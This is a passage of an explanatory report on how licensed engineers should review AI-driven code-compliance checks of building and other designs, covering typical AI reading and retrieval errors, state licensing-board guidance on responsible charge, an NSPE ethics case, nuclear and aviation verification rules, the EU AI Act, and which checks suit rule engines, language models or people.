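# Human checking of AI outputs in regulated engineering design, and when it beats full automation

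## What an AI compliance check produces and what can go wrong with it

Compliance checking means comparing an engineering design with the codes, standards and regulations that apply to it. Building codes, for example, set minimum requirements for matters such as fire safety, structural strength and access for disabled people. Traditionally, senior professionals check the drawings and specifications by eye, which is slow and leaves room for mistakes. Software has done part of this work for years, and developers have more recently added large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can process drawings and the text of building codes without a programmer first encoding every rule.

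The engineer who seals the drawings still answers for them, because a licensed engineer must keep responsible charge (direct control and personal supervision) of sealed work. Someone therefore has to decide how much of the AI's output to examine, which depends on what the output contains and how it can be wrong.

A single check applies one rule to one element or place in the design, such as one clearance at one door. A large building can need a great many checks, since a single jurisdiction may have thousands of rules and one rule may apply to hundreds of doors. A compliance finding is the system's verdict on a check, together with any evidence it gives. The evidence comes from drawings or from a building information model (BIM), a digital model that holds a building's geometry and data about its components.

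### One check from clause to finding

*Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling* (Madireddy, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual stages of automated checking: interpreting the rule, preparing the building model, executing the rule and reporting the result. *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (Gautam, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar sequence for apartment plans. The input there is often only an image, so a separate part of the system must first identify the walls, rooms and fixtures in it.

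In an invented example, the drawing for a new public building in the United States puts a ceiling fan's wall control 52 inches above the floor, where a wheelchair user would reach it from the side. The Department of Justice's *Guidance on the 2010 ADA Standards for Accessible Design*, which explains the federal accessibility standards under the Americans with Disabilities Act, gives 48 inches as the maximum height for a side reach, under section 308.3. That figure comes from the text of the guidance reproduced on Corada, an accessibility website.

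On a correct run, the system retrieves section 308.3, reads 52 on the drawing, connects that number with the fan control, compares it with the 48-inch limit, finds no exception and reports a violation. Each of these steps can fail on its own. A useful finding also gives the clause, the sheet and the height, so that someone else can repeat the comparison.

**The system may retrieve a superseded edition.** The 1991 version of the same standards allowed 54 inches, so a system that retrieves it will compare 52 with 54 and pass the control. Every other step has worked correctly, and the finding may even quote a genuine clause.

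Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*, explain that retrieval software is prone to this because it ranks passages by how closely their wording resembles the question, and a repealed rule may be worded almost identically to its replacement. Often nothing in the passage shows whether or where the document is in force. On 200 questions over about 73,000 Chinese public-service documents, the team's own commercial system, which filters by version and scope before it answers, scored 97.7 against 88.1 for a general hosted service. The two systems also used different retrieval software and language models, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the filter. Systems can also make the opposite mistake of presenting a provision as current before it takes effect. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based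 Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports that a system did this on one in five questions about timing with the paper's two larger document collections.

A check that always uses the newest edition of a standard can still apply the wrong one. According to the International Code Council's training handout *Significant Changes to the ICC A117.1* (2017), the 2012, 2015 and 2018 editions of the International Building Code refer to the 2009 edition of the A117.1 accessibility standard, while the 2021 code refers to the 2017 edition. The 2017 edition has larger wheelchair turning spaces, which the International Code Council applies only to new buildings and facilities. In *Turnaround circle size for additions*, a thread on a forum for building-code users, a user named Mech asked whether an addition to an existing building needed the new 67-inch circle. One reply said that a Pennsylvania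 court had struck down the newer accessibility chapter, which put the state back on the 2009 standard and its 60-inch circle. A forum reply is weak authority for Pennsylvania law, but the exchange shows how the correct answer can depend on the state and the kind of project as well as the date.

**The system can misread a dimension.** If it reads 52 as 42, it wrongly passes the control even though it applied the right edition of the right rule. Current models read text in drawings more reliably than symbols. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on floor plans and other building drawings. Accuracy reached 0.95 on questions about printed text, but exact counts of doors and windows were often right only 40 to 55 per cent of the time. Newer models have come out since, so the gap between text and symbols is a safer guide than the percentages.

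A system can also read a number correctly but mistake what it measures. The accessibility standards require a door opening to have a clear width of at least 32 inches. According to the text given in Corada's *2010 ADA Standards for Accessible Design Pocket Guide*, this width is measured from the face of the door to the stop, with the door open at 90 degrees. A door schedule usually lists the width of the leaf instead. A 32-inch leaf leaves less than 32 inches clear because the open door takes up part of the opening, so a system that compares the leaf width with the rule will pass a door that is too narrow.

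Checks on BIM files can also give wrong results. *ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a project of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, uses language models to write programs that check these files. One of its rules requires a parking bay to be 2.4 m wide and 4.8 m long. The file may store the width and length as typed-in properties, which can be out of date if, for example, somebody redrew the bay without updating them. Measuring the geometry avoids this problem but has others. All four measuring methods that *ARCHER* compares give the wrong result when a column inside the bay reduces its clear width.

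An AI check can assign a value to the wrong object. Suppose an elevation shows a thermostat at an allowed height of 44 inches next to a fan control that is too high. If the system swaps the two heights, it reports the thermostat as too high and passes the fan control. Both findings are wrong, even though every number in them appears on the sheet.

In *LED-BENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 377 questions about 107 large engineering sheets. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 52.65 per cent. They sorted a sample of the errors by the stage at which the model went wrong. Misreading local text or symbols accounted for 12.1 per cent, and attaching a correctly read value to the wrong object for 17.2 per cent. Another 47.3 per cent were wrong relations between objects, such as which spaces connect or which view corresponds to which. In the remaining 23.4 per cent,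 the model had most of the evidence but combined it badly. Li and colleagues chose sheets and questions that demand reasoning, and the questions were not code checks, so the overall score is a poor guide to how often a compliance check fails. But the breakdown suggests that a reviewer who only confirms that a quoted number appears on the drawing will catch a small share of the errors.

A system can get a check wrong by overlooking an exception, or part of one. Say the same room has a second, lower control for the fan. The 2010 standards, in the passage that Corada reproduces, exempt certain redundant controls for a single element from the requirements for operable parts. The control at 52 inches may therefore be acceptable, in which case a system that only compares 52 with 48 will report a false violation. But the last few words of the exemption exclude light switches. If the control were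 a light switch, a system that ignored those words would pass a real violation.

Conditions inside a rule cause the same trouble. The US Access Board, which writes accessibility guidelines, lowers the height limit from 48 inches to 46 where a person must reach over an obstruction more than 10 inches deep. A control at 47 inches is therefore fine on a bare wall but too high behind a deep counter.

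### Flags, passes and the two ways of being wrong

A flag is a finding that reports a violation. A pass is a finding that the design satisfies the check, whether the system reports it or just raises no flag. A false alarm is a flag where there is no violation, and a miss is a pass where there is one. In the examples above, the old edition and the misread height led to misses, the exemption for redundant controls led to a false alarm, and the swapped dimensions led to one false alarm and one miss.

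When a checker leaves an element off its list, the omission has to count as a pass because people will read it as one. Anand and colleagues describe four parking bays, the last of which has a column intruding into it. Their hypothetical checker cannot compute the clear width of that bay and omits it, so the output shows two passes and one failure. An expert would have failed the fourth bay as well. Anand and colleagues penalise the omission by dividing the number of matching verdicts by the number of elements labelled by either the expert or the checker, which gives three out of four here. A reviewer with only the checker's list would need to know already that there were four bays to notice that one was missing.

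Some systems return more than a pass or a fail. The rule for parking bays in *ARCHER* works as a flow chart. A bay with an unrecognised type or an invalid storey name returns an alert, since the model itself needs correcting. A bay on level 1 or above is exempt. If either side measures 10 m or more, the program refers the check to a person, because a bay of that size is probably a modelling mistake. The program tests the dimensions of the remaining bays and returns a pass or a fail. For a reviewer, an exemption is a kind of pass and can be wrong like any other, while an alert or a referral leaves the check undecided.

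Research papers usually call false alarms "false positives" and misses "false negatives", and summarise them in two ratios:

- Precision = correct flags ÷ all flags
- Recall = correct flags ÷ all true violations

*Intelligent Power Grid Design Review via Active Perception-Enabled Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.80 for detecting violations on 12 power-grid drawings. About one flag in four was a false alarm, and the system missed about one violation in five. The test was small, but it shows that a working system can make both kinds of error on the same set of drawings.

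Misses can do more harm than false alarms. When the check raises a false alarm, somebody has to find the control on the drawing, compare it with the rule and close the flag. This takes time, but it does no further harm unless a designer changes a compliant detail without looking. After a miss, nobody has a flag to follow up, so unless another reviewer, a building official or the contractor happens to notice the error, an electrician installs the control at 52 inches. Moving it then means opening up a finished wall, and a missed fault in an escape route or a beam can injure people. Kondratenko and colleagues say that misread drawings easily lead to clashes between building parts, wrong estimates, rework and safety risks.

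### From checking every item to checking none

In item-by-item checking, the most manual form of review, a person decides each check from the rule and the design evidence. Gautam and colleagues describe a large example, the Australian High Life study of apartment design. Research assistants with architectural training extracted data for 122 measures of features such as daylight, ventilation and room size from the plans of 113 apartment complexes, which contained 10,553 dwellings. This was a research project and no permits depended on it, but it involved the same kind of work. Gautam and colleagues also warn that manual extraction brings its own errors, inconsistencies and biases of interpretation, so checking by hand doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

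Full automation, at the other end, means that the organisation accepts the system's verdicts without anyone examining individual checks. The term covers both language models and rule engines, which are conventional software that applies a coded rule and always gives the same answer for the same input. People may still have helped to prepare the system. Anand and colleagues call *ARCHER* a collaboration between humans and software because experts must write out the logic of each rule and label example models before the system can produce a checking program. If an engineer did this preparation carefully but then accepted every verdict the program issued, that would still be full automation under this definition.

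Most practical arrangements fall somewhere in between. Madireddy and colleagues describe a system they call semi-automated, in which a language model writes checking scripts that run inside the design program Revit. Gautam and colleagues note that such checks still need substantial input from people who know the codes. In other arrangements, a person examines every flag and either none of the passes or a sample of them.

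### An invented drawing set with 1,000 checks

An invented example helps to compare these arrangements. A drawing set requires 1,000 checks, and in 50 of them the design violates the rule. The AI flags or passes every check and refers none to a person. It flags 40 of the 50 violations and raises 38 false alarms.

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Pass | 10 | 912 | 922 |
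| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The figures don't describe any particular product. The share of violations flagged, 40 out of 50, happens to equal the recall in the power-grid test, but false alarms make up a larger share of the flags than in that test. On a real project, nobody has the information in the two middle columns. The reviewer receives 78 flags and 922 passes, with nothing to show which flags are the 38 false alarms or which passes are the 10 misses.

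## What regulators and licensing boards require of the engineer who signs

An engineer who seals the hypothetical drawing set is responsible for the 10 violations the AI passed as well as for anything it flagged. In the United States, this duty comes mainly from state law. Each state licenses its own professional engineers, and a state board can discipline them. The boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the licensing exams and a model law that states may copy.

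Licensing boards defined what an engineer's seal means long before engineers had language models, and they have mostly applied the same definition to AI. That definition doesn't specify how many of the 1,000 checks a person must look at. Nuclear and aviation regulators faced a similar question decades ago and gave more definite answers.

### What responsible charge means when an AI did part of the work

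The NCEES model law defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision. *What a PE Says with their Signature and Stamp* (2023), a sealing guide from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), gives that definition and the society's own, more demanding reading. NSPE expects the engineer to take part from conception to completion, and either to make the engineering decisions or to direct the people who make them. An engineer who only reviews finished drawings, with no part in developing them, is not in responsible charge.

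Whether the engineer was in charge of the design therefore depends largely on what the AI did. If an engineer designed the room with the ceiling fan and the AI only checked it, the engineer made the decision about the wall control. A poor check may be careless, but it doesn't change who was in charge. If the AI drew the room and the engineer looked it over afterwards, the engineer may fall short of NSPE's definition even when every dimension is right. An AI that revises part of a layout also makes design decisions, so the engineer has to set its task and limits beforehand and inspect the result. NSPE adds that anyone who wants to modify sealed work must consult the engineer who sealed it, and that the engineer who makes the change should seal the revised set.

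According to NSPE, before sealing documents an engineer should have had input during their preparation, reviewed the final versions, and had the authority and ability to change them. The engineer should also understand the sources of the data, record the assumptions and standards behind the work, and be able to support anything that others contributed. NSPE warns against trusting contributors' technical ability without confirming it. This warning fits a new AI tool well, although NSPE's guide predates most engineering use of language models.

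State definitions of responsible charge vary, and NSPE treats each state's board as the final authority. North Carolina has one of the more detailed rules, 21 NCAC 56.0701(d). According to ethics-training slides hosted by the state's transport department (NCDOT, 2026), the licensee must have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, use the authority to change or reject it while it is still in progress, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. The slides also list measures the board can take after disciplining a licensee, such as restricting the area of practice or requiring a new examination. Eben explains in *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed* that the state's conduct rules bind every licensed engineer and firm. Before a May 2024 amendment, a licensee could have responsible charge only over an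 employee.

### What the boards have published about AI

NCEES adopted Position Statement 6.10, on the responsible use of AI, in 2025. Under it, licensed professionals keep ultimate responsibility for decisions and must not use AI to practise outside their competence. They oversee and validate "all critical processes" and must critically assess AI outputs, "performing independent checks to confirm accuracy and reliability before implementation". Results should be verifiable, with clear documentation of methods, data sources and assumptions.

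Statement 6.10 doesn't bind any engineer by itself, despite its repeated use of "must". NCEES's *Manual of Policy and Position Statements* (2025) presents such statements as the council's positions, and in one clause of 6.10 the council asks member boards to develop their own guidelines or rules. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the full text to its licensees on 23 January 2026 with a covering letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). The board wrote that the statement "has not been adopted into Idaho law or rule" and offered it for awareness and consideration because of a noticeable national increase in the use of AI to produce plans and technical analyses.

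An Idaho engineer doesn't break a rule by ignoring the statement. But in a dispute, a complainant could cite the letter as evidence of what a careful engineer would have known by early 2026.

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors had already concluded that it needed no new rules. Its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI as a software tool and refers licensees to existing rules on sealing, competence and confidentiality. The board advises licensees to review AI outputs to make sure they are "complete, accurate, and consistent" with accepted engineering principles. In a compliance check, completeness is the hardest of these to confirm, because an engineer who examines only the 78 flags can find the false alarms but not the 10 misses.

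In July 2025, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors issued its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. Under the guidelines, a licensee who uses AI, whether as an aid or to produce the final work, "shall" exercise direct control, oversee all data inputs, and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". The board also wants licensees to give the AI only data they have verified as accurate and complete, and to keep records of inputs, processing methods, assessments of the tool and validation procedures.

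These guidelines vary in legal force, with some duties worded as "shall" and others as "should". Several passages quote binding conduct rules, but the sentence that introduces the duty to reproduce the output cites none. In a disciplinary case, the board would probably have to allege a breach of the responsible-charge rule and use the guidelines to show how it interprets that rule.

Architects have had similar advice. Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture* (2024) reproduces the position of the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards, which wants any regulation of AI to keep the licensed architect in responsible control of sealed documents. The council also plans to reassess whether its current tests of responsible control deal properly with AI tools. Outside the United States, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has issued a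 professional standard on AI in surveying. Sensors and Systems' *RICS releases first global standard for responsible use of AI in surveying* (2025) reported that the standard would take effect on 9 March 2026.

All of this guidance puts the duty on the licensed engineer. NSPE has argued that people who develop or deploy AI systems that directly affect public safety should also meet the standards of engineering licensure. Until states adopt a similar requirement, licensing boards won't let an engineer transfer responsibility for a missed error to the vendor, regardless of the purchase contract.

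### An ethics case about a report and a set of plans

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied the idea of responsible charge to AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. A client asked Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, to write a report on an organic contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data, and to prepare design documents for changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had retired. Engineer A used AI software to draft the report and an AI drafting tool, new to the market and to Engineer A, to produce the plans.

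Engineer A compared the report's key facts with journal articles and ran phrases through a search engine to make sure the text wasn't copied, but gave the plans only a cursory review and made some adjustments for site conditions. The client found the report satisfactory apart from small edits, but found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

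The review board judged the use of AI for the report partly ethical. Engineer A was competent in the subject and had checked the text thoroughly, which kept the report under their direction and control. But Engineer A had uploaded the client's information to the AI software without permission and had left out technical citations. The board compared the upload to placing private information in the public domain, apparently because the software was open-source. That reasoning fits a public online service better than an open-source model running on a firm's own computer, which need not send client data anywhere.

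The board found that the engineer acted unethically by sealing the plans and giving them to the client without having maintained responsible charge over the drafting tool and its output. Using the tool was not unethical in itself. The board wrote that AI-generated technical work needs "at least the same level of scrutiny as human-created work", and compared the tool to an engineering intern. An engineer should set guidelines and constraints for an intern, question the intern's recommendations, and understand the result before accepting it.

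The missing safety features are the more instructive of the two errors because they are harder to spot than a misaligned dimension, which a reader may notice on the sheet. To find an omission, a reviewer has to start from the regulations and check that the plans include what they require. Engineer A looked only quickly at the finished plans and had little chance of catching it.

The board was less clear about disclosure. In its discussion, it argued that AI had fundamentally shaped both documents and that its use should therefore be disclosed under the society's code. In its conclusions, it found no professional or ethical obligation to tell the client unless the contract required it, but it encouraged engineers to consider doing so. An engineer can settle the question by addressing disclosure in the contract.

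The opinion interprets NSPE's code of ethics and does not bind state licensing boards. But its reasoning on the plans would easily apply in a disciplinary case, because NSPE's board found that Engineer A had also breached licensing law.

### What "capable of reproducing the output" means for 1,000 checks

Suppose the North Carolina board asks the engineer in the invented example to justify the seal. On a strict reading of the guidelines, the engineer must be able to reach a verdict on any of the 1,000 checks, including the 922 passes, from the clause and the drawing without the AI. If the tool printed only its flags, the engineer can't reproduce the passes, because the engineer doesn't know exactly which checks the tool passed or whether it performed them at all. The engineer also needs the edition of the code and the revision of the drawings that the tool used.

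A looser reading of the duty to reproduce, under which the engineer need only know how to do checks of this kind, is hard to defend. Anyone competent to seal the drawings can measure the height of a fan control and compare it with 48 inches, so on that reading the engineer would satisfy the duty before opening the AI's report. The duty would then add almost nothing to what the North Carolina board says about competence in a separate part of its guidelines.

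The text doesn't support going beyond the strict reading to require that the engineer actually repeat every check. The board wrote "capable of reproducing", and in a later passage it asks that the licensee be able to reproduce results "if necessary". Both phrases describe an ability that the engineer may use only when needed. Repeating every check would also mean that the AI saved no work, since 1,000 checks at an assumed five minutes each take about 83 hours.

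However, being able to reproduce the AI's output doesn't reveal errors unless the engineer reworks some of it. In the invented example, 48 of the AI's 1,000 findings are wrong (38 false alarms and 10 misses). An engineer who reworked none of them could claim in good faith to be able to reproduce all 1,000 and be mistaken about 48. If the engineer reworked one of the misses, they would find a violation where the AI recorded a pass and learn that the output can't be reproduced. The claim is meaningful only if the engineer has tested it on part of the output. The North Carolina board asks licensees to review and validate AI outputs regularly, but it doesn't specify a number or method.

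Running the drawings through a second language model wouldn't count as checking them "independently from any AI program." Using a rule engine probably would, since an engineer can follow its logic, but the guidelines contain no definition of AI that would settle this.

Position Statement 6.10 has the same gap, because "independent checks" could mean one check on every finding or a handful on the whole batch. Its reference to "all critical processes" suggests more checking where an error would have more serious consequences, so a firm could reasonably examine every finding about escape routes and fewer about signs. Until a board decides a case, how much to check remains a professional judgement, and the engineer should write down the reasons for it.

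### Nuclear design requires a second person

US nuclear regulations leave less to judgement. Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 sets quality-assurance requirements for the parts of a nuclear plant that matter to safety. Under its Criterion III, on design control, the plant's owner must have someone verify or check that the design is adequate. The checkers must be "individuals or groups other than those who performed the original design", though they may work for the same organisation.

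Criterion III lists design reviews, alternate or simplified calculations, and a suitable testing programme as ways to verify a design. If the owner relies on a test in place of other checks, the programme must include testing a prototype under the most adverse design conditions. Design changes, including those made in the field, need controls commensurate with those on the original design.

Criterion III requires someone to carry out the verification, whereas the North Carolina guidelines require only the ability to do it. The person verifying doesn't have to repeat the designer's work line by line. A simplified calculation that uses a different method may expose an error that an exact repetition would copy.

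Criterion III also separates two roles that building practice often combines. The engineer in responsible charge must have been involved in the design from the start, while the nuclear verifier must be someone who did not produce it. An engineer who directs an AI to draft a pipe support and then checks the draft has controlled the design, but would have difficulty claiming to have verified it independently. An AI check of the engineer's own design also looks insufficient, since the rule refers to individuals or groups. The cautious arrangement is to have a second engineer verify the design, perhaps with the AI's findings as one input. The regulation was written for human designers, so applying it to AI in this way is an inference from its wording.

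### Aviation software lets a developer check the output or qualify the tool

Aircraft software developers follow DO-178C, a standard from the aviation standards body RTCA. The Federal Aviation Administration recognises it as one acceptable way to show that airborne software meets the regulations. A companion document, DO-330, covers the software tools that developers use.

Under DO-178C, a developer must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output in the way the standard prescribes. Qualifying a tool means producing evidence that it works for that particular use. If people verify the output in full, the tool needs no qualification.

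The amount of evidence depends on the harm the tool could do:

| What the tool could do | Tool qualification level for the most critical software |
|---|---|
| Put an error into the airborne software | TQL-1, the most demanding |
| Fail to detect an error, where the developer also uses its output to drop or reduce some other process | TQL-4 |
| Fail to detect an error, with no other process dropped | TQL-5, the least demanding |

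No building regulator applies these levels to drawings, but the same reasoning works well for the 1,000 checks. If a person decides every check from the rule and the drawing, the AI's reliability hardly affects the result. If the engineer examines the 78 flags and accepts the 922 passes, the tool has replaced 922 human checks, and the engineer needs evidence that it seldom misses violations of those types. If the firm also cancels its usual coordination review because the AI reported few problems, it is using the AI's results in place of a review the AI didn't do, and needs stronger evidence. An AI that revises the drawings can introduce errors, so in aviation it would need the most evidence.

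Qualification applies to a stated use in a stated environment. At TQL-5 the developer defines what the tool must do, tests it against that definition and controls which version is in use. A vendor's general accuracy figure would not replace this evidence. The evidence is hard to keep up to date for a language model, because the vendor may replace the model behind a service and the same drawing can produce different answers on different runs. A rule engine with a fixed version is much easier to qualify.

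### When the EU AI Act would apply

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

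Most design-checking tools probably fall outside Article 14, because checking a building design is not a high-risk use under the Act. A system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, that need an outside conformity assessment. Software that checks drawings of a lift shaft isn't a component of the lift. A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. That list includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and of water, gas, heating and electricity supply, but it doesn't mention design review or building permits.

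The answer could change if a firm used the same software differently. A program that checks a pumping station's design against a code is an office tool. If the operator later connects it to the working station to monitor pressure and trigger a shutdown, it may well be a safety component, and Article 14 would then apply.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

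### New rules and cases in 2026

There is no sign so far that any state board issued a new rule on AI in sealed engineering work in the second half of 2026, but one could easily go unnoticed because NCEES has 69 member boards (*Minutes and Reference Material*, 2025). Those minutes also record a workshop on AI at the council's August 2025 meeting, but the model law still did not cover the subject a year later. In NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), none of the 13 motions from the committee that maintains the model law and rules concerns AI. A motion from the licensure committee would define a seal as representing that the professional "is in responsible control of the sealed document". Even if delegates approved it, the states would still have to adopt the wording.

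Legislatures have been somewhat more active. *NJ Panel Advances Bill Creating AI Rules For Licensed Pros* (Woolston, 2026) reported in May that a New Jersey committee had advanced a bill for a model policy on licensed professionals' use of generative AI. In July, California's engineering board had two bills on its agenda, one on AI safety in utility infrastructure and one on automated decision systems in state agencies.

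Disciplinary decisions will take longer. The California board's *Meeting of the Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists* (2026) gives an average of 841 days from the opening of a complaint investigation to the effective date of a final disciplinary decision in the 2025/26 financial year. At that pace, a complaint opened on the day North Carolina approved its guidelines would end in November 2027. Of the 449 investigations the board completed that year, it referred 17 for formal discipline and 163 for a citation, a lesser sanction. An absence of published AI cases in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that boards accept current practice.

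### What a signer must be able to show

The boards' demands differ in legal force, but an engineer who can produce the following would be well placed to answer any of them:

- how the engineer directed the design while it was in progress, and which AI proposals he or she changed or rejected;
- enough competence to do the checks without the AI, and a working knowledge of the tool's limits;
- the drawing revision, code edition and other data that went into the tool, with evidence that someone verified them;
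- a list of every check the tool passed or flagged, with a record for each finding that lets another person repeat it;
- which findings a person examined, why those, and what errors came to light;
- for the findings that nobody examined, test results for the same version of the tool on similar drawings and rules;
- the client's permission for any confidential data given to the tool, and any disclosure of AI use that the contract requires;
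- on safety-related nuclear work, who verified the design independently and by what method.

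## Which checks to give to software, to a language model and to a person

The 1,000 checks in the invented drawing set are of different kinds, and no single tool suits all of them. Ordinary software can compare a height with a limit, but deciding whether a mechanic can reach a valve takes someone who knows how people maintain valves. An engineer can sort the rules before any checking starts by asking three questions about each one:

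1. Can someone write the rule as an exact test, so that the same inputs always give the same verdict?
2. Is the input already structured data, meaning values in named fields or geometry that a program can measure?
3. Does the verdict need professional judgment?

A rule engine should decide a check when the test is exact, the input is structured and the verdict needs no judgment. When the test is exact but the input is a scanned drawing or a written specification, a language model can extract the values for the rule engine, and a person can confirm them. When the verdict needs judgment, a person should decide, and software can at most collect the evidence.

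### Four rules sorted

| Rule | Exact test? | Structured input? | Judgment? | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A door must have a clear width of at least 32 inches | Yes | Yes in a good building model, no in a scan | No | Rule engine |
| Lighting must stay within the energy code's power allowance | Yes | Partly | Only for unusual buildings | Rule engine, after a language model extracts the data |
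| A note must match the element it points to | In part | Rarely | Little | Person, after a language model proposes the match |
| Equipment must have "adequate access" | No | No | Yes | Person |

Whether software can check the minimum clearance depends as much on the file as on the rule. A rule engine can't read a width from an image, and the plans that Gautam and colleagues want to check are often available only as images. A building model may store the width of a door, but a rule about clear floor space in front of that door is harder to program, because the software has to construct the space, allow for the door's swing and look for obstructions.

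An energy-code limit on lighting is also exact, so software can check it. The floor area may come from the building model, but the fixture wattages are in a PDF schedule, and reading them is a reasonable task for a language model. An engineer may have to decide how to classify a building that is half bank and half café.

The third rule might concern a mismatch between a note and the door schedule. The note calls for a fire-rated door and has a line pointing to door D12, but the schedule gives the fire rating to D21. A rule engine can confirm that both door numbers exist, but it can't follow a line on a scanned sheet. A language model can propose which door the note refers to, but these models often attach information to the wrong object. A person should therefore confirm the match, which takes a few seconds and little expertise.

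No calculation settles what "adequate access" means. *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (Schweidtmann and Demeyer, 2026) gives a similar example from chemical plants, where experienced engineers recognise a neat, maintainable piping layout at a glance but find it hard to express as a rule. A firm can write a house rule requiring, say, 900 mm of free space in front of every valve, and have a rule engine check it. A pass means only that the design satisfies that rule, so an engineer still has to decide whether a mechanic could get a replacement valve through the door and into position.

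### How a rule engine reaches a verdict

A rule engine selects the elements a rule applies to, gets the value it needs from each, tests for exceptions and compares the value with the limit. *Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs for Adaptive Design Review* (Alnuzha and Bloch, 2026) uses a stored rule of this kind for window sills. Under the 2021 International Building Code, as the paper applies it, a sill must be at least 36 inches high if the drop outside is more than 72 inches. For each window, the program finds the rooms on either side, calculates the drop and applies the 36-inch limit only if the drop exceeds 72 inches.

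On one building model, the program passed 48 of 182 windows and flagged 134. Of those that passed, 28 opened onto balconies and 20 were close to the ground. Alnuzha and Bloch compared the results with window schedules exported from the design software and found them all correct. A person could do the same work, but would have to look up the drop, the sill height and the exception for each of the 182 windows without making a mistake.

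Engineers can't always inspect the logic of a commercial rule engine. According to *Assessing the Viability of LLM Agents for Generating Reusable Compliance Checking Functions* (Fuchs, Hellin and Borrmann, 2026), users of Solibri, a widely used checking program, can change the parameters of its built-in rule templates but can't see how the rules work. Checks that go beyond these templates require programming in Java. An engineer who relies on such a program should therefore keep a set of small models with known answers to test it.

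### Design-rule checking of electronic layouts

Electronic design offers the clearest case for full automation. A chip layout consists of flat shapes on several layers, and the factory that makes the chip sets rules for those shapes, such as the minimum gap between them. Design-rule checking software measures the shapes and reports the type and location of each violation.

All three sorting questions are easy to answer here. The rules are numerical, the input is geometry, and nobody has to judge whether a gap is wide enough. The factory also works from the same geometry that the engine measures, so no typed-in dimensions can fall out of date, as they can in a building model.

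People can't check as many gaps by hand as software can. If a layout has two million gaps between neighbouring shapes and a person needs one second for each, the work would take about 23 days without a break, and nobody could concentrate for that long. The engine applies the same comparison to every gap. If the coded rules are correct, no trial against human checkers is needed to show that software should do this check.

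Chen, Pu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SGLayout* that a circuit layout can satisfy the factory's design rules without having the connections the designer asked for. In their system, a language model writes programs that draw layouts for photonic and other circuits. A standard design-rule engine checks the factory's rules. The system checks the designer's requirements separately, using a library of 74 functions that engineers wrote, some of which count components and ports. A model that accepts images checks for gross visual faults.

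The system passed 76.79 per cent of 112 layout tasks, compared with 50.89 per cent for the strongest alternative. The result reflects the whole system, including how it traces each fault back to the code that caused it, so it doesn't measure what design-rule checking contributes alone.

### One wrong rule, many wrong verdicts

If a rule in a rule engine is wrong, the engine repeats the mistake in every project that uses the rule. For example, if a programmer types 84 inches instead of 48 as the limit for a side reach, the engine will pass almost every control that is too high. A human reviewer who misreads a dimension usually gets only that check wrong. One risk of automated plant design that Schweidtmann and Demeyer list is that an error in a shared check could spread to many designs at once.

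A program that applies a correct rule can still give wrong results if its input is wrong. Fuchs and colleagues tested checking programs on building models that had not been used to write them. One program, which measured the thickness of floor slabs, had worked perfectly on earlier models. In the new models it missed all three slabs outside the permitted range, because the file stored the thickness under the German label "Dicke". Another program checked stair risers against a maximum of 180 mm. It found all three violations in the new models, but its precision of 0.30 implies seven false alarms. Riser data can be inconsistent within one file. In one example, a standard field gave 0.55 m while another field gave a maximum of 0.18 m.

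This consistency also makes such errors easier to find, because a few well-chosen tests can expose a fault that affects thousands of checks. For the side-reach rule, an engineer could place controls at 47, 48 and 49 inches in a small model, along with one that qualifies for an exception and one with no recorded height. The program should refer the control without a height to a person. This test matters most, because a program that passes that control would also hide missing data on every later project.

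### A language model extracts the data and an engine decides

Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Building Code Review*, connected a language model to COMcheck, a US Department of Energy program that checks buildings against energy codes. Their worked example asked for the lighting power allowance of a 500-square-metre bank under ASHRAE Standard 90.1-2022, an American energy standard. The check has four steps:

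1. The language model turns the question into a floor area, a building type and an edition of the standard.
2. It converts the units and sends these inputs to COMcheck.
3. COMcheck calculates the allowance from its coded rules.
4. The language model writes the answer in a sentence, and the system keeps a machine-readable copy.

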